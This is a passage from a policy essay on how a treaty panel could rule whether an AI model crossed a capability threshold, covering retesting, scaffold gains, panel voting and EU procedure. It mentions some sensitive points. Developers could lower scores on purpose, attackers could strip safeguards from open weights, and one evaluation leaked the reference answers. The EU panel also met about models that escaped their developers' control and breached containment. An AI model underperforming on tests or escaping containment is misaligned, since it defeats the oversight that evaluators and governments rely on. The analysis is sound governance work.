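AI disputes also differ in who controls the evidence. Anti-doping agencies hold the samples, so an athlete who stops cooperating can't prevent a retest, whereas the developer's state would normally hold the model's weights and logs. Under the Code, arbitrators may draw an adverse inference if an athlete refuses a timely request to appear and answer questions. A treaty could extend this rule to a state that refuses access to weights, provided that the panel had offered reasonable protection for secrets. The panel should still explain how much it infers from the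 refusal, because a state might withhold even a harmless model's weights for fear of theft.

The largest difference between anti-doping and AI disputes is that athletes consent to arbitration in advance. Sinkewitz had signed an agreement in January 2011 that sent doping disputes to arbitration and excluded the ordinary courts. He later tried to end it because he couldn't afford the proceedings, but CAS ruled that it still had jurisdiction, and he signed a new agreement when he applied for his next racing licence. Federations can insist on such terms because they control access to competitions, but no comparable authority can stop a powerful state from developing AI.

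States can accept a panel's jurisdiction when they join the treaty, before they know whose model will be in dispute. They could also make shared benefits, such as access to other members' test results, depend on accepting the panel's findings. But a state that expects to lose can still withdraw or ignore the ruling, and the others would then have to decide how strongly to respond.

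## When should a settled finding be reopened?

Suppose the panel in the invented case tested the model as thoroughly as the treaty required, got 31%, and found that it had not crossed the 40% threshold. Two years later, a graduate student publishes a new scaffold, and the same weights score 47% with it. The panel made no mistake, but its finding no longer describes what people can do with the model.

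A finding of "not crossed" becomes outdated because it depends on the methods available when the laboratory ran the test. Better scaffolds, prompts and training recipes, as well as cheaper computing, can raise the score obtained from the same weights. A finding of "crossed" becomes outdated more slowly, since a model that once broke into a system can do it again against the same defences.

### How much an old model can gain

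Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that people apply after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use a web browser. To compare techniques that help with different tasks, they estimated how much extra training would have had the same effect:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

C is the computing used to train the model, and C′ is the amount a model without the technique would need to perform equally well. For example, Toolformer, a small model that learned to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3's training used about 20 times as much computing, so Toolformer's gain on those tests was above 20. Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and the fine-tuning they needed typically took less than 1% as much computing as the original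 training. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's papers and did not have high confidence in any single estimate.

Newer models also improve on retesting. CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. In late 2025, its creators reported a score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5 with their own scaffold. About a week later, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reported 78% with a scaffold that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The score rose to 95% after the creators corrected grading errors and removed a task that nobody could reproduce any more. If a treaty had set a limit of 60%, the finding would have changed from below the limit to above it in about a week.

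*Self-Harness* (2026) describes a method that automatically revises a model's scaffold. With the same weights, tools and budget, the method raised the score of GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld, a test of everyday tasks in simulated apps.

Such gains do not transfer reliably between models or tests. On CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.1 did almost 10 points worse with Claude Code than with the older scaffold. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Opus 4.5 did badly with Claude Code on a task that allowed only a limited number of queries. In several runs, it used most of its queries on an automated script without printing the results.

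Cheaper computing can have a similar effect without any new method, because an attacker with a fixed sum can then afford the larger token budgets that raised scores in AISI's hacking tests. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that changing the scaffold can also reduce costs, sometimes making the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper. But they had too little data to say how scaffolds improve over time, so a panel can't yet predict how many points a given set of weights will gain each year.

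### The case for finality and the case for revision

A state that wins its case will want the ruling to last, because its developer may have released the model, and hospitals and companies may have built products on it. Retests also take specialists away from newer models, which are usually more dangerous. A rival could bring repeated challenges just to keep a competitor busy.

Repeated tests produce more false alarms, just as trying many scaffolds does. If a model's true score is exactly 40% and a laboratory retests it every six months for five years, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Dividing the 5% error rate among the ten retests corrects for this, as it does for scaffolds, and raises the decision limit for the named test to about 43.3%.

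The challenger can reply that an attack on a hospital does the same damage even if a panel cleared the model two years ago. Permanent clearance would also encourage developers to get their models tested early, before anyone had built a good scaffold for them.

The case for revising a finding is stronger when it determines what people may do with the model in future than when it determines whether someone deserves blame for past actions. A treaty can therefore let a new finding change the model's status while protecting those who relied honestly on the old one.

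### Two legal models

The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, treats its judgments as final but allows revision under Article 61 of its Statute. Geiß (2003) noted that until shortly before then, the court had ruled on only one request for revision, from Tunisia, and had unanimously found it inadmissible.

A treaty panel might hear a request close to one that Yugoslavia made to the International Court of Justice. In 1996 the court ruled that it could hear Bosnia's genocide case against Yugoslavia. After the UN admitted Yugoslavia as a new member in 2000, Yugoslavia asked the court to revise that ruling. It argued that its admission showed that in 1996 it had not been a party to the court's Statute or bound by the relevant part of the Genocide Convention. In *Application for Revision of the Judgment of 11 July 1996* (2003), the court rejected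 the request by ten votes to three. It held that a new fact can justify revision only if it existed at the time of the judgment, and that Yugoslavia was relying on the legal consequences of later events.

A challenger with a new scaffold could also argue that the 47% shows an ability the weights always had. This is more persuasive than Yugoslavia's argument, because the weights have not changed. But if the treaty's threshold depends on what a named attacker could do, the relevant fact has changed, since no attacker had that scaffold when the panel first ruled. Under Article 61, the old finding would then probably stand, even if the model had become much more dangerous.

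The EU AI Act's rule for reconsidering a model works almost the other way round. It applies when the European Commission has designated a model as posing systemic risk and the provider wants to escape the designation. The European Commission's *Article 52* page gives the current text, which compares with the ICJ's rule as follows:

| | ICJ Statute, Article 61 | EU AI Act, Article 52(5) |
|---|---|---|
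| Who may ask | A party to the case | The provider of the designated model |
| Grounds | A decisive fact that existed at the time, unknown to the court and to the party asking, and not through that party's negligence | "Objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision |
| Earliest request | On discovery of the fact | Six months after the decision |
| Latest request | Six months after discovery, and never more than ten years after the judgment | No limit stated |

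The six-month wait protects the Commission from repeated requests, but the Commission can still designate a model at any time, so no provider gets a permanent clearance. This arrangement is sensible when a single regulator decides whether to act. Under a treaty, however, a rival would often be the one asking to reopen a case, so the panel needs a way to reject weak requests quickly.

A treaty should provide for a correction when the panel missed something that was already true, and a reassessment when circumstances have changed since the finding. On CORE-Bench, the grading errors were there from the start and Claude Code was already on sale, so a panel could have corrected its finding. If a panel had judged GLM-5 before the *Self-Harness* method existed, the model's later score with that method would justify only a reassessment.

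The ICJ's rule on negligence would be a poor fit, because a challenger that carelessly failed to try Claude Code could not ask for revision, and the public would bear the risk of its mistake. It would be better to let the challenger ask and make it pay for the retest. The ten-year limit is also hard to defend here, because a dangerous model stays dangerous for as long as someone has the weights. The limit makes more sense for borders, which need to become settled eventually. El Salvador asked for revision of a ruling in its border dispute with Honduras one day before the limit expired (International Court of Justice, 2003).

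### When to test again

The panel could write the conditions for a reassessment into its original finding. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) similarly asks developers to state in advance which foreseeable conditions would undermine their case that a model's risks are acceptable. It also asks them to update their report if one of those conditions occurs, the model gets new tools or more computing, serious incidents happen, or evaluation methods improve materially. In the invented case, the panel might say that its finding holds until a published method raises the hacking scores of comparable models by nine percentage points, the gap between 31% and 40%.

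The panel should check a published gain before ordering a full retest. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) describes an automated search that seemed to have rescued a badly performing model by improving its scaffold. Later audits found that the starting set-up had failed to read any of the 556 answers in a corrected re-evaluation, and that the software had been sending the model the reference answers. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), a small model's score rose from 0.330 to 0.386 over ten rounds of scaffold changes. When the researchers ran the original and final scaffolds on the same machine on the same night, the gain was at most 0.019, within the noise.

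A referee laboratory could catch such errors by running the old and new scaffolds on an older model, using hidden tasks. The panel would move on to the disputed model only if the new scaffold still performed better. The International Court of Justice similarly decides whether a request to revise a judgment is admissible before it reconsiders the judgment.

Triggers fail if nobody publishes the new method, so the treaty also needs scheduled retests. Under the code of practice, developers update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, for instance if the model's capabilities have not changed. A panel could use the same interval for models close to the threshold and a longer one for weak models. A rough guide is

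time until the finding expires = (threshold − score) / expected gain per year.

If experts expected scores to rise by 12 points a year, a score of 31% would expire after nine months and a score of 3% after about three years. When a finding expires, the developer's state should have to show again that the model is below the threshold, because otherwise that state could benefit from delaying the retest. The estimate of the yearly gain will be little more than a guess at first, but the panel can improve it by retesting a few old models every year.

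A safety margin set in advance would make reopening less common. Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer", under which protective measures start before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. The code of practice also requires a margin for improvements after the assessment. If the treaty added 10 points for future gains on top of the allowance for measurement error, the clearance limit for the wider ability would fall from 32.9% to about 23%, and the invented model would not pass. But no margin can cover every case. GLM-5 gained 40.6 points on AppWorld, and with a margin that large, even a model that scored zero could not clear a 40% threshold.

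Retests also need the original weights, which is another reason for the sealed deposit. The laboratory should store the tasks, the scaffold and a copy of any website the tasks use. CORE-Bench lost a task because a paper's data had disappeared from the internet. The laboratory can then check that it still gets 31% with the old method before it tries the new one. If it gets 38%, something other than the new method has changed.

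### Who is in breach?

Suppose the panel clears a model in January 2027, the developer releases it, and a reassessment in March 2029 finds that it has crossed the threshold. The developer's state should not be in breach for those 26 months, because the panel had cleared the model. The state should have to restrict the model from March 2029, perhaps after a short transition so that hospitals that use the model can replace it safely.

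The answer changes if the state did not rely on the old finding honestly:

| Why the finding changed | Effect on past conduct |
|---|---|
| Someone developed a better method later | No breach |
| The laboratory made an honest error | The panel corrects the record, but the state is not in breach |
| The state or its developer hid a higher score | Breach from the date of the original finding |
| The developer later got a higher score and did not report it | Breach from the reporting deadline |

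The last row matters because the developer will often be the first to discover a new capability. Its engineers improve scaffolds every week and may see the model solve restricted tasks long before an outside laboratory does. A duty to report could discourage developers from looking, so the treaty should also require them to retest at fixed intervals.

### Models that nobody can recall

A company that controls access to its model can withdraw the model after a new finding. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that developers permanently lose this option when they publish the weights. Anyone can keep a copy, remove the safeguards and run the model on a private computer.

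Attackers can also fine-tune open weights, which may add abilities that no scaffold would have brought out. In *SIA* (2026), a model given further training programmed a graphics chip in ways that the original never had with any scaffold. Attempts can be cheap. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

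For open weights, the panel therefore has to do most of its work before release. It should test fine-tuned versions and use a larger safety margin. The developer could also offer the model through its own interface for six months while outsiders look for better methods, then publish the weights only if the model is still below the limit when retested. The code of practice lists delaying the publication of weights as a possible safeguard.

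Restricting open releases has drawbacks. Open models let people keep their data private, adapt a model to their own work and do safety research that requires the weights. A large margin would block some harmless releases, and delaying a release achieves little if a developer outside the treaty has already published an equally capable model.

Reopening the case after a model's weights have been published is still useful, even though it can't undo the release. Governments can warn the owners of vulnerable systems and tell hosting companies to stop distributing the weights. The panel can also use a larger margin next time. A state that permitted the release under a valid finding should not be in breach for failing to retrieve copies it can't reach.

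### Reversing a finding of "crossed"

A developer should be able to overturn a finding that its model crossed the threshold if the evidence was wrong, for example because the tasks had leaked or the laboratory had tested different weights. It should not have to wait six months to report such an error. The EU's rule may exclude these errors, because it requires reasons that have arisen since the decision, and a fault in the original test arguably arose before it.

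A lower score on a later test is not enough to reopen a finding, because a change to the scaffold can lower the score. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna rewrote its own scaffold and its average score fell by 9.23 points, mainly because the new version deleted information the model needed. A developer could produce a similar drop on purpose. A developer that wants a finding reopened should therefore have to explain why the earlier successes no longer count, and the referee laboratory should rerun the original method.

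New safeguards don't change a finding about the weights, and a version trained to remove the ability needs its own test.

Better defences are a stronger reason for reversal. If the treaty restricts models that can break into "well-defended" systems, a model that met that threshold in 2027 may no longer meet it in 2032 because defences have improved. The panel could then lift the restriction from 2032 without declaring the original finding wrong. It should test the model against the systems that hospitals and power companies actually use, since many install security updates late.

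## How should a divided panel report to governments?

Nine experts can read the same logs and test results and still split five to four on whether a model crossed a threshold. In the invented case, the panel could report that split as an unqualified finding that the model crossed the threshold, a 60% probability that it did, or a majority opinion with a dissent. Ministers might well act differently depending on which version they read.

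| Form of report | What governments learn | How people could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Forced consensus | What every member is willing to sign | One member can block the finding, or weaken the wording until it means little |
| Majority vote | Which view has more support | States can compete over appointments, and officials can present a 5–4 result as settled fact |
| Probability range | How sure the members are and how far apart they are | Each government can quote the end of the range it prefers |
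| Named dissents | Who disagrees and why | A member can dissent on a government's instructions, and officials can leave the dissent out when they quote the report |
| Finding split by question | Where the disagreement lies | Whoever words the questions can influence the outcome |

A panel can combine these forms. The EU AI Act's scientific panel decides by majority, as did the arbitrators who ruled 2–1 against the cyclist Floyd Landis. A majority can also publish its probabilities and the minority's reasons.

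Probabilities sometimes show that a disagreement makes no practical difference. For example, a treaty might require tighter security when a model has more than a 10% chance of having the restricted ability, and ban the model above 90%. If the nine members' estimates run from 30% to 80%, they all agree that the treaty requires tighter security but not a ban.

### Consensus with room for a minority

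The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP). Its work includes advising governments on who still needs methyl bromide, a pesticide that the treaty has largely phased out. Governments set the panel's current rules in 2012, in UNEP's *Decision XXIV/8*. Members serve as individuals and take no instructions from governments. They write reports by consensus, but the reports "must reflect any minority views appropriately". TEAP can't rewrite the work of its specialist committees, but it can add comments and, if the committee's chairs agree, correct factual or editorial errors.

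In 2022 the methyl bromide committee considered three exemption requests. TEAP's *Evaluation of 2022 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2022) records that members debated the issues until they reached consensus and that no minority positions arose. Readers can't tell from this whether everyone was convinced or some members gave in.

A consensus can also include people who did not examine the evidence closely. In 2009 the committee worked in two halves. TEAP's *Evaluations of 2009 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Matters* (2009) describes how each half sent its recommendations to the other so that the whole committee could agree on them electronically. A treaty panel should state who examined which evidence, so that governments don't assume all nine signatories checked it independently.

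The committee's handling of missing evidence is a more useful model. In its 2022 interim report, it classed two of the three requests as "unable to assess". Australia's request depended on whether its regulator would approve a substitute that July, and Canada had to update its national strategy. Under the procedures in UNEP's *Review of the working procedures and terms of reference*, the committee must explain what information was missing. The country then has until early August to supply it, and the committee reassesses the request later that month. A treaty panel with the same duty to explain what is missing and a similar deadline would find it harder to use "not determined" to avoid an uncomfortable vote.

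Two committee members also withdrew from recommendations about particular countries' crops, although the rules did not require it, and remained available for technical questions. A treaty could let experts from the developer's and challenger's states answer the panel's questions without voting, since they often know the test best.

Scientific bodies that already report on AI have an easier job, because they don't rule on individual models. The International AI Safety Report, written by independent experts and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the range of opinion where experts disagree. Its 2025 edition notes that they differ greatly on how likely people are to lose control of AI in the next several years. This approach suits a survey of research, but a government deciding whether to restrict a particular model also needs to know which view the panel finds more convincing,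 and by how much.

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. During the negotiations, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested a two-tier design in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. A committee of experts would agree on an annual report by consensus and include all credible positions. A council of 40 states could then add dissenting footnotes, or change the text by a two-thirds vote. Morse and colleagues expected this process to make the report more relevant to governments, and to be faster than one that required consensus among states.

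The General Assembly did not create such a council. A council might have worked for a broad annual survey, but in a treaty dispute it would let 27 states rewrite a technical finding about a rival's model. Footnotes from states would do less harm, as long as readers could tell them apart from the experts' dissents.

### Words for uncertainty

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, gives its authors a fixed vocabulary. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, define two scales. Likelihood is a probability:

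| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Confidence runs from very low to very high and is not a probability. It depends on how good the evidence is and how much the experts agree. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, the authors report that without assigning a confidence level.

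A treaty panel would often need both scales. In the invented case, it might be virtually certain that the model's true score on the 100 named tasks is above 40% in the challenger's set-up, because a model with a lower true score would be very unlikely to average 46%. It might have only medium confidence that the model can break into well-defended systems, because most of its evidence comes from a single benchmark.

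The vocabulary can hide disagreement, since an expert who puts the probability at 67% and one who puts it at 98% can both sign a finding of "likely". Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a numerical range when there is enough information for one. They also warn against using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. A panel with no useful evidence should therefore say so instead of reporting 50%, which readers could mistake for the result of a careful assessment.

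Numbers help readers too. In experiments by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, people took the IPCC's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and printing the numbers beside the words reduced this misreading. The IPCC's guidance also suggests giving both sides of a probability, since a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving. A treaty panel could write "80% likely to have crossed, 20% likely not to have".

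### The dissents over Iraq's aluminium tubes

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA argued that the tubes' precise dimensions and finish meant they could only be for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Experts from three of the Energy Department's laboratories disagreed, because the dimensions were far from ideal for a centrifuge, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Evidence on Iraq’s Aluminum Tubes Misrepresented*. The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought the tubes were for ordinary rockets.

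The classified estimate recorded these dissents. Its main text, quoted in Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?*, stated that "most agencies" saw the purchases as compelling evidence of a renewed enrichment programme. That count gave the Energy Department, whose laboratories had worked on centrifuges for decades, no more weight than agencies that knew much less about them.

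A week before Congress was due to vote on the use of force, the CIA released a public version of the intelligence estimate. Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) compares the two texts. The public version left out the dissenting agencies and referred to what "most analysts" believed. It also left out a box of confidence levels and deleted "we judge" or "we assess" from five key findings, which turned opinions into statements of fact.

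Seeing the dissents did not necessarily sway readers. National Journal (2006) revealed that the president received a one-page summary that recorded the disagreement about the tubes. The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS, 2003) recounts that senior officials at first spoke as if nobody disagreed, and later tried to discredit the dissenting analysis. Senator Bob Graham said that reading the full estimate led him to vote against the war, but it isn't clear that many of his colleagues would have done the same.

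A Senate committee later concluded that the available information had indicated that the tubes were for rockets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Panel Blasts Pre-War Intelligence*. On 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion, the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that it had found no evidence that Iraq intended the tubes for anything except rockets.

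A treaty can help keep disagreements from being left out of the public report by having the panel write that report itself, with the same votes, probabilities and dissents as the confidential one. If dissenters name a test that would settle the point within a fixed time, the treaty could also require governments to wait for the result before taking any step they can't reverse, with temporary precautions in the meantime. Without the time limit, a state could arrange dissents to cause delay. People remember the dispute over Iraq's aluminum tubes partly because the dissenters were right, but a panel's dissenters will sometimes be wrong.

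Publishing dissenters' names helps readers judge their expertise but exposes them to pressure from their home governments. A panel could instead publish each dissenter's field and reasons and keep the name confidential.

### Three experts and three questions

Even an honest vote can produce a finding that nobody on the panel believes. Suppose three experts have to decide whether the challenger has shown that a model crossed the threshold. They agree that this requires fair elicitation, a score above the decision limit and a test of the right model. Each of them rejects a different one of these premises:

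| | Was the elicitation fair? | Does the score exceed the limit? | Was it the right model? | Did the challenger show a crossing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expert B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Expert C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Vote | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 3–0 |

If the panel votes by premise, it votes on each of the three requirements and draws its conclusion from the results. All three pass, so the panel finds that the model crossed the threshold. If the panel votes by conclusion, each expert weighs everything privately and votes once, and the panel unanimously finds that the challenger has not shown that the model crossed it.

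Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that any voting rule will sometimes give contradictory results if it accepts any consistent set of individual views, treats all experts equally and decides every question in the same way from the votes on that question alone.

The premise vote can lead a panel to accept an unlikely conclusion even when each premise is likely. If three independent premises each have a 66% chance of being true, the lowest figure that counts as "likely" on the IPCC's scale, the chance that all three are true is 0.66³, or about 29%.

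Voting by premise has an advantage, though, because it lets the panel correct individual mistakes one question at a time. Suppose each of three experts judges each premise correctly 70% of the time, or 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The two methods then perform as follows:

| | Experts right 70% of the time | Experts right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true: premise vote finds a crossing | 48% | 92% |
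| All premises true: conclusion vote finds a crossing | 27% | 82% |
| One premise false: premise vote wrongly finds a crossing | 13% | 2.6% |
| One premise false: conclusion vote wrongly finds a crossing | 6% | 1.9% |

A panel that voted on each premise would miss fewer dangerous models but would cause more models to be restricted on faulty evidence. Governments that worry most about missing dangerous models should therefore prefer this method, while those that want strong protection for the accused state should prefer a vote on the conclusion. The real figures would differ from these because experts who read the same file tend to make the same mistakes.

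Premise voting is also easier to manipulate. If the chair combines the questions about elicitation and the model into one, "Was the test valid?", experts A and C both answer no. The premise fails 2–1 and the finding changes, although nobody has changed their mind. An expert who opposes the overall finding also has a reason to vote against premises they accept. The treaty should therefore set the list of questions before any case arises, and experts should give reasons for each answer.

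A vote on the conclusion alone hides why people voted as they did. In the Iraq estimate, the Energy Department agreed that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme, but not that the tubes were part of it. A count of agencies would have grouped the department with the CIA and hidden its objection to one of the CIA's main pieces of evidence.

The panel could hold both kinds of vote and publish the full table. It would find a crossing only if both votes supported one. If they conflicted, as in the example, it would report "not determined" and check the easiest premise first, probably the model's identity. If the hashes matched, C would accept all three premises, but A and B would still not support a crossing. If extra runs then convinced B that the score was above the limit, both votes would support a crossing, with only A dissenting over elicitation.

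### Pooling expert judgement

When experts disagree about a probability, the panel can combine their estimates instead of voting, most simply by averaging them. But an average of 50% could come from nine people who all said 50%, or from a group split evenly between 10% and 90%, so the panel should publish the individual estimates too. The median is harder to manipulate than the mean. If eight members say 80% and the ninth says 0%, the mean falls to 71% but the median stays at 80%.

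Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that members write down their own assessments before any discussion, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed during the Cold War, also keeps the assessments anonymous. Experts submit estimates, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own, usually over several rounds. Because they are anonymous, they don't have to contradict a senior colleague in public or defend an earlier answer.

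In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on Delphi. The method was more accurate than a plain average of separate estimates in 12 comparisons, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. It was more accurate than ordinary group discussion in five comparisons, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. Many of these experiments used students answering general-knowledge questions, so they are only modest evidence about specialists judging an AI model.

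Roger Cooke's "classical model" gives more weight to experts who have shown that they judge uncertainty well. The experts first answer questions in their field to which the organisers already know the answers, giving for each a range they are 90% sure contains the true value. An expert gets a high weight if their ranges are narrow and contain the true value about nine times in ten, and little or no weight if they contain it only four times in ten. Abigail Colson and Cooke re-examined 33 studies in 2017 and found that in most of them the weighted answers outperformed a simple average, including on questions not used to set the weights.

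A treaty panel could ask its members to predict how older models scored on unpublished tests. It could then weight each member's judgment by a track record that both sides could inspect, instead of arguing about whose experts were more eminent. But members who predict benchmark scores well may not be good at judging what a criminal group could do with a model.

Pooling also can't remove a mistake that everyone shares. Before the biology trial, even the most accurate group of forecasters expected about three times as many novices to succeed with AI as actually did, so giving that group all the weight would still have produced a badly wrong forecast.

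How to combine estimates also depends on whether the experts have different evidence. Suppose three of them start at 50% and each moves to 70%. If they all read the same file, the combined answer should stay near 70%. If each examined separate, independent evidence, the panel should multiply the odds:

(0.7 / 0.3)³ ≈ 12.7, which is a probability of about 93%.

A panel that divides the work among its members should record which evidence each member relied on. Otherwise it can't tell whether three estimates of about 70% rest on the same evidence, which would justify reporting 70%, or on independent evidence, which would justify about 93% if the members started from even odds.

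### What the report should contain

A usable report can begin with one page. This is how it might look if a third laboratory had failed to reproduce the challenger's score:

| Part of the report | Entry in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Question | Did the model's true score exceed 40% on the treaty's named test, with resources that a criminal group with $1 million and six months could have? |
| Version tested | Weights with the recorded hash, without safeguards |
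| Effort | Challenger's scaffold, ten times the home laboratory's budget, five runs, no fine-tuning |
| Result with uncertainty | Challenger: 46%, standard error 1.3 points, decision limit 42.1%. Third laboratory, with the same package: 37% |
| Points agreed | All nine members accept that this was the right version and that a criminal group could match the effort |
| Points disputed | Six members think the third laboratory's machines were faulty. Three think the challenger's package left something out |
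| Probability that the model crossed | Median 80%, individual estimates from 35% to 95% |
| Test that would settle it | A referee laboratory runs the challenger's package on fresh machines within 30 days |

The row for points agreed keeps the parties from reopening questions the panel has already answered. In the row for the deciding test, the panel should also say what each result would mean. Here, eight of the nine members might commit to finding that the model crossed the threshold if the referee's score exceeds 42.1%, and otherwise to finding that the challenger has not shown a crossing. The ninth should explain what other evidence he or she would need.

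Most ministers will read only the headline, so the members should agree on its wording, and the dissenters should approve the sentence that describes their view. In this case the headline could be: "The panel has not yet determined whether the model crossed the threshold. Six of its nine members think it did, three doubt the challenger's result, and a test that should settle the matter will finish within 30 days."

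## How would a case run, and what applies until it is decided?

In the invented case, the referee test that should settle the dispute would take 30 days, on top of the weeks the panel had already spent. Meanwhile, customers are either using the model or waiting for it. A treaty therefore needs a timetable for disputes and a rule for models whose status is undecided.

### Who decides in the draft treaties

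Under Article XI of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft, a state that suspects another of a breach notifies that state, the new agency's Director-General and its Executive Council. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to clarify it. If the concern remains, the accuser can ask the Council to adjudicate. The Council may have the agency's technical staff collect documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. If the Council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions.

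Five days is long enough to explain a mix-up, such as the challenger having tested an early checkpoint, but much too short for a new test. The article sets no deadlines for the later stages. The Council, which consists of 15 governments, would both weigh the technical evidence and decide whether a state had broken the treaty. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including the United States and China, always have seats. Neither the voting rules nor the article on disputes requires a government to stand aside when its own developer is accused. An expert panel could fit into this procedure at the closed technical sessions if the Council had to accept the panel's finding about the model and decided only what should follow.

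The draft is more precise about inspections. A majority of the Council can approve one, and the inspected state must then open the site within 24 hours. Both states have to approve the inspectors, so the agency draws up lists of acceptable people in advance. The parties should likewise agree on referee laboratories in advance. If they waited until a challenge, the accused state could reject candidates for months.

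*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would give the decision to testing bodies. Its proposed treaty sets a computing threshold above which developers must accept audits of their models, security and management. An international network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. These institutes have testing staff, which a council of diplomats lacks. But the two laboratories in the invented case could be national institutes, each answering to its own government. The network would then need a neutral member, or a separate panel, to decide between them.

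All three major proposals before the US Congress in early December 2026 would give the decision to a new regulator in the Commerce Department, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The regulator could block dangerous models, and one proposal, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released. Another country would have little reason to accept the regulator's decision about an American model as impartial.

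### The European procedure

The EU has the most detailed procedure already in force. A provider can contest a model's classification, and independent experts can warn about a model through a separate route.

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for "high-impact capabilities", or of learning that it will. It can attach arguments that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission considers these arguments insufficient, the model stays in the stricter class. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the official guidelines, such a model counts as posing systemic risk from the moment it met the legal conditions. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, so a provider that ignores the extra duties while it waits risks being found in breach of them.

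The second route is through the scientific panel, whose 60 members the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026. They serve for two years in a personal capacity and may not work for an AI provider. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that Article 90 lets the panel send a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the stricter class. "Reason to suspect" is a low standard, which is appropriate because an alert is only a request for the Commission's AI Office to look into the matter.

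Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), an alert needs a simple majority of all the members, so at least 31 of the 60 must support it. The AI Office then has two weeks to open an investigation, demand measures from the provider or close the alert. The two weeks start when the alert is complete, so a request for more information postpones the deadline.

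The EU panel's rules on confidential evidence would be a poor model for a treaty panel. Its rapporteur (the member in charge of a task) can ask the AI Office to obtain documents from a provider if a third of the members support the request. If the AI Office agrees, only the rapporteur and the members assigned to help, normally two, may read them. As many as 57 members could vote on an alert after hearing only their colleagues' account of the main evidence. The regulation also doesn't require the panel to hear the provider before it votes. These shortcuts may be acceptable for an alert, but every member who votes on a binding finding should see the evidence, which is easier to arrange with nine people than with 60.

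Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on these alerts during the year from August 2025 until it gained full enforcement powers. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until ten months into that year, so for most of it nobody could issue an alert. A treaty body should have its panel in place before the first threshold takes effect.

The Commission's powers under the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and most of its known steps since then have been to ask questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. In September, a spokesman warned that the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 9 October, the panel held a special meeting about models that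 had escaped their developers' control. It then contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic, and the AI Office asked the companies about every instance in which a model had breached containment.

The European Commission's official account of the panel's November meeting, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, and its page about the panel mention neither an alert nor a provider contesting its classification. Both could have happened in private, since the regulation does not expressly list alerts among the documents to be published. Either way, there is no public example of how long a contested European case would take.

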